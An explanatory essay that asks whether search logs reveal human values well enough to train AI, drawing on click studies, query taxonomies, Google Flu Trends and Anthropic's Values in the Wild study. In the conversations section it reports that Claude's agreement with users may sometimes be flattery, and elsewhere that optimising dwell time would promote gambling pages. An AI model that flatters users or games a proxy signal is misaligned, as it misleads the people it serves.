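# Search Logs as a Source of Human Values for Training AI

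## What a search log records and why it might teach values

A search log records the queries people type into a search engine, the results the engine shows them, the results they click, and details such as time, place and device. Search companies have kept these logs since the 1990s, mainly to improve their results and advertising.

An AI system that acts for people should act on what they value, but nobody has yet written down what people value precisely enough for a machine to follow. Developers could try to infer it from behaviour instead, and search logs record much of what people do when they want something, sometimes something they have told no one about. The question is whether these records show what people value well enough to train an AI system on them. A value here means something a person considers worth caring about and would still endorse on reflection, whether or not their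 behaviour matches it. This is a working definition, and philosophers have rival theories of value.

### The fields of a log

The following three searches are invented. One person makes them on one evening.

| Time | Query | Result clicked | Time on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:10 | how to stop gambling | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 23:12 | gambling debt help | 3 | 4 minutes |
| 23:50 | free spins no deposit | 1 | 25 minutes |

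Free spins are turns on an online slot machine that a casino gives away to attract players, and "no deposit" means that the player doesn't have to pay any money in first. A session is a series of searches like this that one person makes in pursuit of one or several related aims.

The table leaves out most of what a search engine would store. The fullest public list of fields comes from a competition case. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to share search data with rival search engines. The Commission's public explanation of the order, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, gives the main categories of data. PPC Land, a trade publication that went through the text of the decision, lists the individual fields.

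Google must hand over each query both as the user typed it and as the user or Google changed it, for instance through autocomplete or spelling correction. If the log held only the corrected version, words Google chose would appear to be the user's own. Google must also provide the query's language, the location and the type of device.

The log also records the results shown, clicked or not, and their positions on the page. A US court, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, described user data as what Google collects from the pairing of a query with the response to it. A click is hard to interpret without the rest of the page. The European decision, as reported by PPC Land, gives the example of the abbreviation "odm", which may refer to hockey results or to original design manufacturers. Suppose that 70% of users click a sponsored hockey result, 10% an unpaid hockey link and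 20% an unpaid link about manufacturers. Anyone who sees only the unpaid clicks will count twice as many for manufacturers as for hockey, although 80% of users wanted hockey. Similarly, the meaning of the click on result 3 at 23:12 depends on whether results 1 and 2 were loan advertisements or debt charities.

For each element of the page, the decision calls for the order and duration of clicks, any return to the results page, hovering, scrolling and swiping. Dwell time is how long a person stays on a result before returning to the results page or leaving, but the decision uses the term for time spent on the results page itself. That time can be the best available sign of satisfaction when the engine shows the answer there and leaves nothing to click. Logs can also show reformulation, the rewording of a query. If many users type one query, click nothing and then type a similar one, the second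 wording probably serves them better.

The account, network address and device number are identifiers that tie these records to a person. Google must delete all of them, along with the exact time of each query, before it shares anything. Without identifiers, the three gambling searches appear unrelated. Even with them, somebody has to decide where a session ends. Many log analysts end a session after thirty minutes without activity, and by that rule the search at 23:50 starts a new one.

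Researchers call clicks and dwell time implicit feedback, which is behaviour that an observer interprets as a judgement, rather than a rating given on purpose. The interpretation can be wrong. If someone spends twelve seconds on a page about how to stop gambling, the log doesn't show whether they found the page useless or saw a helpline number at the top and rang it.

### Who holds the logs and what researchers can see

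Google owns most of this material. For years it handled about 90% of US search queries, according to the Department of Justice, and the European Commission puts its share in Europe above 90%. FindLaw, a legal information site, describes a "super query log" named Glue in which Google collects data on how people interact with results. According to court papers quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of user data.

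Courts and regulators have begun to open these logs, though only to competitors. The American remedy and the European order differ in scope, frequency and duration, but both oblige Google to share query text, click behaviour and data on how users interact with results (Francis and Dewes, 2026). According to Google, applicants under the European order must run a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass an independent audit, so a university would not normally qualify. The European Commission also forbids recipients to train general-purpose AI models on the data, so even those who qualify could not use it for the kind of training discussed here. Google has until November 2026 to finish the dataset.

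Researchers outside the companies work with much less. *The Archive Query Log* (Reimer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) tabulates 14 public and 31 private logs from a literature review. AOL released the best-known public log in 2006. It covers 36 million queries and about 657,000 users, one of whom reporters soon identified by name. The table marks four logs as still available for download. None of them lists users, and only one lists clicks, a collection of 18.8 million clicked query-document pairs from Microsoft's Bing. Newer releases tend to offer data derived from clicks. The *LongEval 2025 Web Retrieval Collection* (2025), for example, contains 9,000 training queries from the search engine Qwant, with relevance judgements from a click model, which statistically estimates how relevant a page is from who clicked on what.

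The Archive Query Log is the largest public example. Most search engines write the query into the web address of the results page, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, holds many of these addresses. Its crawlers came across some, and users asked for copies of others. The log therefore covers only searches whose addresses the Internet Archive holds. From about a billion archived addresses, Reimer and colleagues extracted 356 million queries, 64.5 million of them unique, to 550 search providers over 25 years. They estimated that the log had 166 million result pages and 1.7 billion results, as they had yet to download 96% of the pages. The current version, according to *An Open SERP Mining Infrastructure for the Archive Query Log*, contains 553 million result pages from 775 providers, and the project has downloaded and parsed 40% of those pages. (SERP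 stands for search engine result page.) To use the 2022 version, researchers submit software to a platform instead of receiving a copy of the data. The platform runs the software without an internet connection, and reviewers check the output before anyone else sees it.

The archive doesn't record users, sessions or clicks. It could hold at most three queries and three lists of results from the gambling session, with nothing to connect them, and only if those pages happened to be saved. The number of times a query appears in the archive is also a poor measure of how often people searched for it, since the same results page may turn up in several captures. Reimer and colleagues argue that the lists still contain some information about past clicks, because the providers used their own click data to rank the results. That makes the archive useful for training search engines, but it is much weaker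 evidence of what any one person wanted. To learn that, outsiders have to rely on old log releases or on studies that the companies conduct or permit.

### Raters, reward models and behaviour

The usual way to teach an AI system preferences starts with paid raters. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes two answers to the same request, and a rater marks the better one. Once enough comparisons have come in, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard form the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

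P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. The score serves as the training signal, the number used to tell better outputs from worse ones. Some developers now have another AI model do part of the rating from written principles, but the later steps are much the same.

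Raters are slow and cost money. They mostly judge other people's requests, under instructions from the developer, and nothing in their own lives depends on the answer.

A search log looks good beside this because it is large and cheap. The dataset that Google offered in Europe before the 2026 order left out most rare queries but still had around 30 billion rows a quarter, according to PPC Land. It is cheap because the engine collects it in the ordinary course of business. Google's indicative price for a full quarter was between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, or roughly 0.005 to 0.03 cents per row. No one could hire a rater at anything like that rate, although the comparison overstates the log's advantage, since each row was a count over many users and not a considered judgement.

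The other attractions concern the quality of the data. People type things into a search box that they might not say to a rater or a survey interviewer, and Reimer and colleagues note that a frequent user's log can reveal a lot about that person's state of mind and health. Searchers also have a real stake in the results, since someone who looks for help with gambling debts at 23:12 has to live with the consequences of the advice they find. A developer has reason to hope that this candour and these stakes make the record truthful, but that needs to be tested.

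The training method would also need little change. A searcher who passed over results 1 and 2 and clicked result 3 has, on one reading, made two comparisons, 3 over 1 and 3 over 2, and a developer could feed both into the formula above as if a rater had made them. Search engines already do something close to this when they learn to rank pages from clicks. But a rater has read both answers and knows what question they are being asked, while the searcher may never have looked at result 2 and was never asked to compare the results.

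### Where the idea comes from

In the 2000s, the journalist John Battelle gave the accumulated record of searches its best-known name, the "Database of Intentions". He described it as "a massive database of desires, needs, wants, and likes". His original definition also listed what others could do with it, including subpoena it and exploit it.

Jansen brought the definition into the research literature in *Preserving the Collective Expressions of the Human Consciousness*, a short position paper from 2007. He thought Battelle's description was right but too narrow. He argued that a query captures a "gap", an incident that sends a person to the Web for information or a service, and that no other source records such incidents over time on that scale. He compared query logs with cave drawings and papyrus scrolls, and complained that nobody knows what the first search query was. He proposed that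 universities, search companies and governments should preserve the logs together, work out how to remove identifying details, and perhaps wait for a period before letting anyone read them. He wanted to preserve the logs as heritage, so that later generations could study what people had asked, and did not suggest that a machine should learn from them what goals to pursue.

In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Armstrong (2020) asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people want, for data to test his ideas about deducing human preferences. He wanted a dataset that covered more than a thousand people and showed real humans making non-trivial decisions in circumstances that were not too complicated. The replies mentioned online auctions, elections, casinos, dating sites, film choices and clicks on advertisements, but not search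 logs. One commenter considered game scores a dull proxy for human value and preferred games with aesthetic choices. Another said he had won an earlier contest on building such datasets by arguing that the approach would not work.

Search logs far exceed the first of Armstrong's conditions but do badly on the second's requirement of simple circumstances. An observer of a chess game knows the legal moves and what counts as winning, whereas an observer of the gambling session knows about ten links and three short phrases. The log omits the reasons for the search and most of the alternatives to it. For example, the engine has no record of what the person did between 23:16 and 23:50 that changed the direction of the evening.

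### The case in seven premises

Someone who wants to train an AI system on search logs because they show human values is committed to something like the following.

1. Queries show what people intend and care about.
2. Clicks show which results they prefer.
3. Those preferences show their values.
4. A system trained on the signal stays faithful to those values while it optimises the signal.
5. Interested parties do not distort the record.
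6. Privacy can be protected without ruining the data.
7. The use is legitimate.

Inferring a person's values from the log relies on the first three premises, each of which depends on the one before. In the first premise, an intention is what a person is trying to get done with a particular search. The preferences in the second are revealed preferences, a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices. The invented session casts the most doubt on the step from preferences to values. The person spent 25 of a little over 29 recorded minutes on the free-spins page, about 86% of the time. By dwell time alone, free spins are what this person wants most. The words typed at 23:10 suggest otherwise, and the log doesn't show which of the two the person would endorse on reflection.

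If a developer gets this wrong and trains on dwell time anyway, the fourth premise fails in practice, because a system that is good at raising dwell time will find more pages like the one at 23:50. The fifth premise is needed because casinos and their marketers have a financial interest in which page comes first for that query. The last two premises are different in kind, because privacy or legal requirements could rule out using even a perfectly informative log, and a log that meets them all could have lost the links between searches that made it informative.

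### How well is "well enough"

Each premise is only partly true, and how true each must be for the argument to work depends on what the trained system is for.

Search logs are good enough for ranking pages if, averaged over many searches, an engine orders results better with them than without them. This standard is low, and a wrong guess means only that the user loses a few seconds and has to search again. Meeting it requires a weak form of the premise about clicks and no assumption about values. Search logs already meet it, and the European Commission ordered Google to share its data because it considers that no rival can match Google Search without such data.

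A personal assistant, meaning an AI system that answers and acts for one user over months, has to be right about that user, not just about the average person. It must also distinguish the user's lasting aims from passing impulses, because it will have occasions to serve either. An assistant that had learned from the session above might block casino offers at midnight or might present the best ones, so the step from preferences to values matters here. The assistant need not infer everything from the log, because it can ask the user and the user can correct it. But the developer needs a history tied to an account, which anonymised data lack.

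The third use is to set the goals of a general AI system that acts across many areas of life, with more skill than the people it learned from. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the strictest version. The system would learn an explicit utility function (a formula that scores possible courses of events) from human behaviour and then maximise it. The approach is related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. Much work in that field aims only to imitate people, which can at best match their performance. Ambitious value learning is meant to capture what humans care about well enough that the system can do better for them than they could for themselves.

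That requires an account of human error. A system that copies the 25 minutes has learned a habit, and improving on that habit requires knowing whether the visit was a mistake. Shah doubts that the project can succeed even with unlimited computing power and the freedom to place a person in any simulated situation and watch what happens. A search log contains only a small part of that ideal data, taken from situations nobody designed. Small errors also matter more here than in ranking, because a powerful system pursues whatever goal it was given. In the discussion under his essay, however, Shah allows that a somewhat inaccurate utility function might still lead to a very good future. A developer could also use the log as one source among several, alongside what people say when asked directly.

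## What queries show about intentions and attitudes

The first premise is that queries show what people intend and care about. A query is weaker evidence of this than a choice, because choosing one option means rejecting others. Someone who buys a red car has turned down the blue one next to it, but someone might search for "red car" because they were in an accident with one. The query shows what the person wanted to know about at that moment, and an observer has to guess why.

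### Sorting queries by purpose

Search engines have made such guesses for over twenty years, because they can return better results when they identify what the searcher wants. *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002) divides queries into three classes. Users make navigational queries, such as "greyhound bus", to reach a particular site. They make informational queries, such as "normocytic anemia", to learn something they assume some page contains. They make transactional queries to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file.

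Broder estimated how common each class was by showing a pop-up survey to random users of the search engine AltaVista, about 10% of whom responded, and by sorting 400 queries from the engine's log.

| Class | Survey of users | Query log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

The survey figures for the last two classes are estimates from a sample of 200 responses in which users explained in their own words what they were looking for. The two columns are similar, which suggests that an analyst with only the log gets the overall proportions roughly right. But the columns cover different searches, so they can't confirm that the analyst classified any single query correctly. Broder also counted every query that fitted neither of the other classes as informational, and he wrote that inferring intent from a query is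 usually "a wild guess".

Two years later, Rose and Levinson (2004), in *Understanding user goals in web search*, expanded the three classes into a hierarchy with finer categories, such as seeking advice or entertainment. These categories come a little closer to what a person cares about, since someone who wants advice usually has a decision to make. But they still describe only the kind of help the person wants and leave out the reason.

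People rarely state the reason for a search in the query. In *Different Degrees of Explicitness in Intentional Artifacts*, Strohmaier, Prettenhofer and Lux call a query explicit if it contains a verb and names something the person wants to bring about or avoid. "Buy a used car in Miami" is explicit by this definition, but "car miami" is not. In their earlier work, they found that between 1.69% and 3.01% of queries were highly explicit. They don't know whether people prefer short queries or have adapted to engines that match words. In the gambling session from the previous section, "how to stop gambling" is explicit, unlike "free spins no deposit", but it still doesn't show whose goal it is. The person might have typed it on behalf of a brother. Strohmaier and his co-authors call this kind of difficulty the "goal verification problem". Researchers mostly work with anonymised logs and could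 rarely track down the searchers to ask them.

Language models have made the sorting much less work. *In a Few Words*, a 2025 comparison of methods for classifying short queries, tests two of Meta's Llama models on Broder's three classes. It gives the models only the query, because a search engine has to classify a query before the user clicks anything. Some versions of the instructions list clue words, such as "buy" and "download" for transactional queries and "login" for navigational ones.

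Models can also help define the categories. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of how people use Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot Chat, combined categories generated automatically from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations with a list from product managers. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation. It also saw three other prompts from the same conversation, because a prompt like "give me 10 more" can't be classified on its own.

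How good are the labels? The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two labellers for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Search Arena* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.65, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, for human annotators who each chose one main intent for 100 prompts to language models with web search. If chance alone produced 20% agreement, for instance, two people would reach that figure by agreeing on 72% of prompts, since (0.72 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa rises to 0.79 when a match on either of the top two intents counts. On a separate sample of 150 prompts in English, Russian and Chinese, GPT-4.1 and the humans reached 0.812 by this looser standard, so the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

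However, this agreement is between observers, who could all be wrong about the user in the same way. Some researchers have asked users about the categories themselves. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024) reports that two human coders checked an early taxonomy for Microsoft's Bing Chat by discussing 30 conversation segments. Researchers on the 2024 study then presented a revised version to 411 participants. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar check with 712 participants. Users can confirm that "problem solving" and "leisure" are sensible categories, but this doesn't show whether a model put a particular query in the right one.

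### One query, opposed aims

Suppose three people type "how do groomers gain a child's trust". One is writing a novel, one is worried about a daughter's new online friend, and one wants to abuse a child. Broder's scheme correctly classifies all three queries as informational, but that label leaves out why each person is asking, which is the only morally important difference between them.

A hypothetical population has 500 offenders, 100,000 worried parents and 1,000 novelists. If 10% of the offenders, 1% of the parents and 10% of the novelists type these words, offenders make 50 searches, parents 1,000 and novelists 100. An offender is ten times as likely as a parent to type the query, yet offenders account for only about 4% of the 1,150 searches. A system that treated the query as a sign of sexual interest in children would be wrong about 22 people for every one it got right. A system that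 assumed every searcher was a parent would be right 87% of the time but would never recognise an offender or a novelist.

A system learns roughly that second policy when it goes by the most common meaning of a query, and it misreads people with unusual aims. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Searchers' Queries and Information Goals*, Downey, Dumais and colleagues (2008) studied this mismatch between common words and rare goals in web search logs. They found that people's behaviour after a query differed significantly with the rarity of the query and of the page they ended up on.

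In other cases, people with opposed aims want the same result. Someone who wants an abortion and someone who wants to picket the clinic may both search for its address, and the same page satisfies them both. A search engine can serve both without finding out which is which, so engineers have had little reason to learn to tell such people apart, even over decades of improving search. Anyone who wants to learn values from the logs can't avoid this problem.

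The rest of the session often helps show who typed a query. If the next query is "how to talk to a 12 year old about online strangers", the searcher is probably a parent, while "how to find a literary agent" suggests a novelist. But an offender may have no reason to type anything else that gives him away, and a curious person may not search again.

### Racially charged searches and the Obama vote

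Much of this uncertainty shrinks when researchers study whole regions instead of individuals. The best-known example is *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2014), which examines how many votes Barack Obama lost because of racial prejudice. This is hard to measure with surveys because many people hide their prejudice from interviewers.

He had reason to expect people to be more candid in their searches, which they usually make alone. The word "porn" appears in more American searches than "weather", while only about 20% of Americans say in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, that they have watched a pornographic film in the past year. Broder had similarly found that queries with sexual content made up about 12% of AltaVista's log but under 1% of the searches by people who agreed to take his survey.

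Stephens-Davidowitz measured the share of each area's Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that contained the best-known racist slur against Black people, in the singular or plural. He left out later years so that hostility to Obama himself would not inflate the measure. About a quarter of these searches also contained the word "jokes", and most of the top searches led to derogatory material. The areas with the highest rates were in both the South and the North, including southern Mississippi, southern Oklahoma, rural Illinois, upstate New York, West Virginia and both sides of the border between Ohio and Pennsylvania.

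Not everyone who searches for the slur is a racist. The method works as long as people with other motives make up a similar share of the population everywhere, because they then raise every area's rate by a similar amount and the differences between areas remain. Stephens-Davidowitz illustrates this with the word "God". Its top related search is the video game *God of War*, yet the word's search rate accounts for 65% of the variation between states in belief in God. The rate for "gun" accounts for 62% of the variation in gun ownership.

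He then compared Obama's share of the two-party vote in 2008 with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who had stood in 2004, across 196 media markets (television regions) that contain over 99% of American voters. The model was

Obama's share − Kerry's share = β₀ + β₁ × search rate + controls + error

β₁ is the change in the vote associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the search rate. His controls included unemployment, the candidates' home states, census region, age, education, ethnic make-up and subscriptions to gun magazines. He also controlled for searches for "African American", for profanity, and for the alternative spelling of the slur that appears in nearly all rap songs, so that interest in these subjects would not be mistaken for prejudice. With all controls included, β₁ was about −1.78 percentage points. The average market's search rate is 2.34 standard deviations above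 that of the most tolerant market, which gives an estimated national loss of about 4.2 points (2.34 × 1.78). For 2012 he estimated a loss of 4.0 points. His estimates are 1.5 to 3 times as large as survey-based estimates.

The New Republic's *How Many Votes Did Racism Cost Obama?* disputes the size of the effect. Democrats had been losing ground in Appalachia and the South for years, and western states, where the search rate is low, tend to swing towards whichever party is out of power. Ohio County in West Virginia moved towards the Republicans, relative to the country, by an average of 4.9 points per election between 1992 and 2004, and then by 5.02 points when Obama ran. The article shows that the same search data "predict" the results of earlier white challengers such as John Kerry and Michael Dukakis, though the relationship is less steep. It accepts that racism may explain part of Obama's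 collapse in Appalachia, but argues that it lost him far fewer than five million votes.

Stephens-Davidowitz reports several tests relevant to this objection. When he controls for earlier trends in the Democratic presidential vote, β₁ barely changes. The search rate has no significant relationship with changes in votes for the House of Representatives over the same period. It also doesn't predict how Obama's vote changed between 2008 and 2012, as it should if areas with high search rates were simply drifting away from the Democrats. This last test is weaker than it looks, because The New Republic's explanation involves both the South and the West. Obama was the incumbent by 2012, so a western swing against him could have offset a continuing southern decline and left no visible pattern.

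Opinion polls provide stronger evidence. In February 2008 pollsters in all 50 states asked people how they would vote if John McCain, the eventual Republican candidate, faced Obama, and if he faced Hillary Clinton. Among white voters, Obama did worse than Clinton in the states with high search rates, and the search rate accounted for 49% of the variation in the gap between them. Both Democrats faced the same opponent in the same month, so regional drift can't account for the difference. Polls from 2007 that compared Obama with John Edwards, another white Democrat, in 17 states show the same pattern.

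The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain. The American Prospect answered critics by pointing to work by the political scientist Brian Schaffner, who used a different kind of measure. In Stephens-Davidowitz's comparison, Schaffner's figure comes to 2.0 points, about half of his own estimate. He would attribute the difference to what people hide from surveys. But nobody has a direct count of prejudice, so we can't tell whether the survey estimates are too low or the search estimate is too high.

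This result supports the first premise, because a search rate revealed an attitude that people conceal, and that attitude predicted voting. But the method relied on conditions that a developer would often lack. Stephens-Davidowitz chose a word with an unusually clear meaning, checked its search rate against election results, and drew conclusions only about regions. His method can't identify which searchers in West Virginia are prejudiced, and a personal assistant would need that sort of information about its user. Other researchers claim less for such data. *Endorsing narratives of white replacement*, a study of the conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations, treats searches on the subject as a measure of public attention, which can come from both believers and opponents.

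### Google Flu Trends and the stability of search data

Stephens-Davidowitz used search data to explain past elections. A system trained on search logs would have to keep interpreting them correctly over time, and Google's attempt to track influenza shows how that can fail.

Google Flu Trends used current searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors with flu-like symptoms, ahead of the next official report. Google selected queries whose frequency had risen and fallen with past reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which bases its figures on surveillance reports from laboratories across the country. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's figure for the proportion of doctor visits involving flu-like symptoms. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Parable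 of Google Flu* that this happened even though Google had built Flu Trends to predict the CDC's figures.

Lazer and colleagues name two causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. The first, "big data hubris", is the assumption that a very large dataset can replace traditional measurement. With enough candidate queries, some will match the flu season by chance, as searches about a winter sport might. The second, "algorithm dynamics", is that Google keeps changing its search engine and people keep changing how they use it, so the link between a query and an illness may not last from one year to the next. People also search for flu symptoms when they are well but have just watched a news report about flu.

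Lazer and colleagues argue that the failure was avoidable and that recalibration could have fixed most of it. In *Twitter*, part of a later exchange, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) added that such problems are not inherent in big data. Google closed the service in 2015. Recalibration works for flu because the CDC keeps publishing figures to correct against. No equivalent agency measures values, so a model whose estimates of them were off by a factor of two might run for years before anyone noticed.

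Most outsiders who study current searches use Google Trends, a public tool that shows the relative popularity of search terms by place and time, based on a sample of searches. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) explains that Google draws a new sample each day at midnight UTC, so a researcher who repeats a download the next day can get different numbers for the same past week. The problem is worst for rare terms. As a rule of thumb, the relative error of a count is one divided by the square root of the number of matching searches in the sample, which is 1% for 10,000 matches and 20% for 25. Google also changes its sampling method occasionally, and after a change in January 2022, search volumes were higher than in earlier data.

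Resampling of this kind can undo published results. In *When Samples Shape Significance*, Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026) re-estimated findings from 24 papers in leading economics journals, using 40 fresh samples for each, in a setting where they could observe repeated draws from the same process. The t-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty, shrank by 31% on average. Economists conventionally treat a t-statistic of about 2 as the threshold for significance, so a reduction of that size would turn a significant 2.5 into an insignificant 1.7. This should worry anyone who relies on a single download from a source that changes its sample daily.

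Google warns that Trends is "not a perfect mirror of search activity". Trends shows rare terms as zero, removes repeated searches by the same person, and in rare cases includes automated queries. In *Google search data for psychological scientists*, Moon and Barlev (2026) think the tool is useful in psychology but warn that careless users can easily rely on meaningless data.

*Prediction of Prefecture-Level Subjective Well-Being in Japan by Using Google Trends* (2026) comes closer to the subject of values. It tested whether search data could help predict how satisfied people in each prefecture would say they were in 2025. Socioeconomic data and the passage of time explained 64.2% of the variation, adjusted for the number of predictors. Adding search data raised that to 67.5%. The searches contained some information about well-being, but ordinary statistics already provided most of what the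 model could predict.

### What people do not search for

All these studies rely on what people typed, and people search mainly for what they lack or don't know. If a man has lunch with his mother every Sunday, his log may contain no trace of her until he types "care home fees", and anyone reading it would then see her only as an expense. People also rarely search for good health, a secure job, old friends or clean water until something goes wrong.

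The number of searches on a subject is a poor guide to its importance. "Weather" appeared in about 81 times as many American searches as the slur that Stephens-Davidowitz studied, and "migraine" appeared in about 30% fewer than the slur. This doesn't mean that Americans care more about the weather than about pain. People look up the weather often because it keeps changing, but most of them rarely need to look up their religion or their children's names. A model trained on raw frequency would give most weight to whatever people need to check repeatedly.

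Searches can still reflect beliefs that people take for granted, as the result for "God" shows. Believers don't need to ask whether they believe, but they search for prayers, churches and verses, and those searches form a pattern across whole states. Researchers could recognise the pattern because they had surveys of belief to compare it with. Without such surveys, they would have trouble telling a subject that people don't care about from one they take for granted.

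Search data also leave out people who ask a neighbour or a priest instead of a search engine. In 2007 nearly 70% of Americans had internet access at home, and Google's users were somewhat more affluent than average. Differences in internet access, Google's market share, digital literacy and language complicate comparisons between countries, according to *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a guide to using online data in health research. It also lists news coverage, public campaigns and celebrity endorsements as causes of searches that have little to do with the searchers' own health. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026) uses Google's annual "Year in Search" lists, which limits it to the countries and years for which Google publishes them.

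Even active searchers leave an incomplete record, because autocomplete supplies some of their words and people search less freely when they think someone is watching.

### Reading values from conversations

People now ask AI assistants many of their questions, and they often explain their situation when they do. The person in the gambling session might write, "I promised my wife I'd stop, and I've just had an email offering me free spins." That sentence includes the promise, the person they made it to and the source of the temptation, none of which appears in the three queries.

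The largest attempt to extract values from such conversations is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It began with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. A language model removed those in which Claude's answers relied mainly on facts, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then identified the values in each conversation and gave them short labels, such as "family bonds". To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations, and the system dropped any label that came from only one or a few conversations. Human reviewers who checked the method judged that the extracted values represented the conversation accurately 98.8% of the time.

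The study is mainly about Claude's values. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence the model's response, and they found 3,307 of them. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%. These values partly reflect the users, since Claude often repeats a value that the user has expressed. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the research, says that Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Anthropic can't tell from these results when the agreement is appropriate and when it is flattery. It adds that what counts as expressing a value isn't clear-cut, and that Claude may be biased towards finding its own principles when it labels the values.

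The researchers also recorded human values, and found 2,483. Users stated at least one in 45.1% of the conversations, a far higher share than the 2% or 3% of queries that state a goal. The figures are not directly comparable, because the conversations were selected for being subjective and the queries were of all kinds. The most common human value was "authenticity", at 3.8%, followed by "efficiency" and "clarity". Most of the top ten, which also include "directness", "accuracy" and "simplicity", sound like what someone wants from an email that Claude is helping them write. People tell an assistant what it needs to know for the task, and mention their deeper commitments only when the task involves them.

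Huang and colleagues inferred Claude's values from its choices as well as its words, citing the economic theory of revealed preference. For users, they counted only explicitly stated beliefs or preferences, again to protect privacy. In one of their examples, a user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion wants everyone to come so that the family grows closer. The system records "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", although the user alludes to the difference in cost. A developer could collect many more human values by removing that restriction, but would then be guessing at motives, as with queries.

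## What clicks show about preferences

A click is closer to a choice than a query is. Someone who opens the third result on a page has left others unopened, and the second premise treats the click as a sign that they preferred that result. But they may never have looked at the others, and if they open the top result, it may be only because it is at the top. Researchers have studied these problems for more than twenty years and found that they limit what a developer can learn from a click.

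### What searchers see before they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell students while they searched with Google. Each student had to answer the same ten questions. Five asked for a particular web page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students chose their own queries and didn't know the researchers were interested in how they used the results page. Of the 34 students in the first round, 29 produced usable eye-tracking data.

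Participants generally read the results from top to bottom. They looked at the first two about equally often and at the later ones less, with a drop around the sixth or seventh, where the visible part of the page usually ended. Before clicking result 3, they had looked at result 2 in 83% of cases and at result 1 in 74%. About half the time, they had not looked at the result just below the one they clicked. A person therefore probably saw and passed over the unclicked results above a click, but may never have seen those below it.

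In the second round, 22 new students answered the same questions, and the researchers secretly changed the order of results for some of them. One group saw Google's order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their titles and extracts looked.

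Reversing the order of the results moved the average position of a clicked result from 2.66 to 4.03. The average would have stayed the same if the students had chosen by position alone, and would have moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten (11 − 2.66) if they had chosen by merit alone. The actual change was about a quarter of the change expected from merit alone. The comparison is rough because someone who reads from the top may stop at the first result that seems good enough, but it suggests that position had a large effect.

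The top two results give a cleaner test because the students looked at both about equally often. The table shows the number of results pages on which a student clicked one of the two but not the other.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
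| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the better result was in first place, the students almost always chose it. When it was in second place, they chose the worse one 15 times out of 24. Joachims and his co-authors call this trust bias, because they think the students relied on Google to put the best result first. In a fuller account of the experiments, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) report that position influenced the students' choices and conjecture that trust was the cause.

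The students' clicks also depended on the quality of the rest of the page. The results they clicked had an average rank of 2.10 in the judges' ordering, where 1 is best, when the page kept Google's order, and 2.45 when that order was reversed. People lower their standards when the page is poor, so a click may mean only that a result looked better than the others they had seen.

### Reading clicks as comparisons

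Joachims and colleagues conclude that a click is fairly good evidence that the person preferred that result to another they had seen, but poor evidence that the result is good. Their main rule assumes that people prefer a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. If someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5, the rule implies that they preferred 3 to 2, and 5 to both 2 and 4.

In the first round, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, close to the 89.5% rate at which two judges agreed with each other. Guessing would give 50%. In the second round, agreement was 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the order of the results reversed, so the rule still worked when the ranking was bad. When judges read the web pages and not just the extracts, the comparisons agreed with them 78.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% between judges.

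A variant that used only the last click on each page was slightly more accurate, at 83.1% in the first round. Ranking later clicks above earlier ones agreed with the judges 67% of the time in the first round but only 47% in the second. Ranking a clicked result above the unclicked one just below it reached 84% in the first round, but part of that agreement came from Google usually putting better results higher. Someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62%. On the reversed page, the rule's accuracy was 70%.

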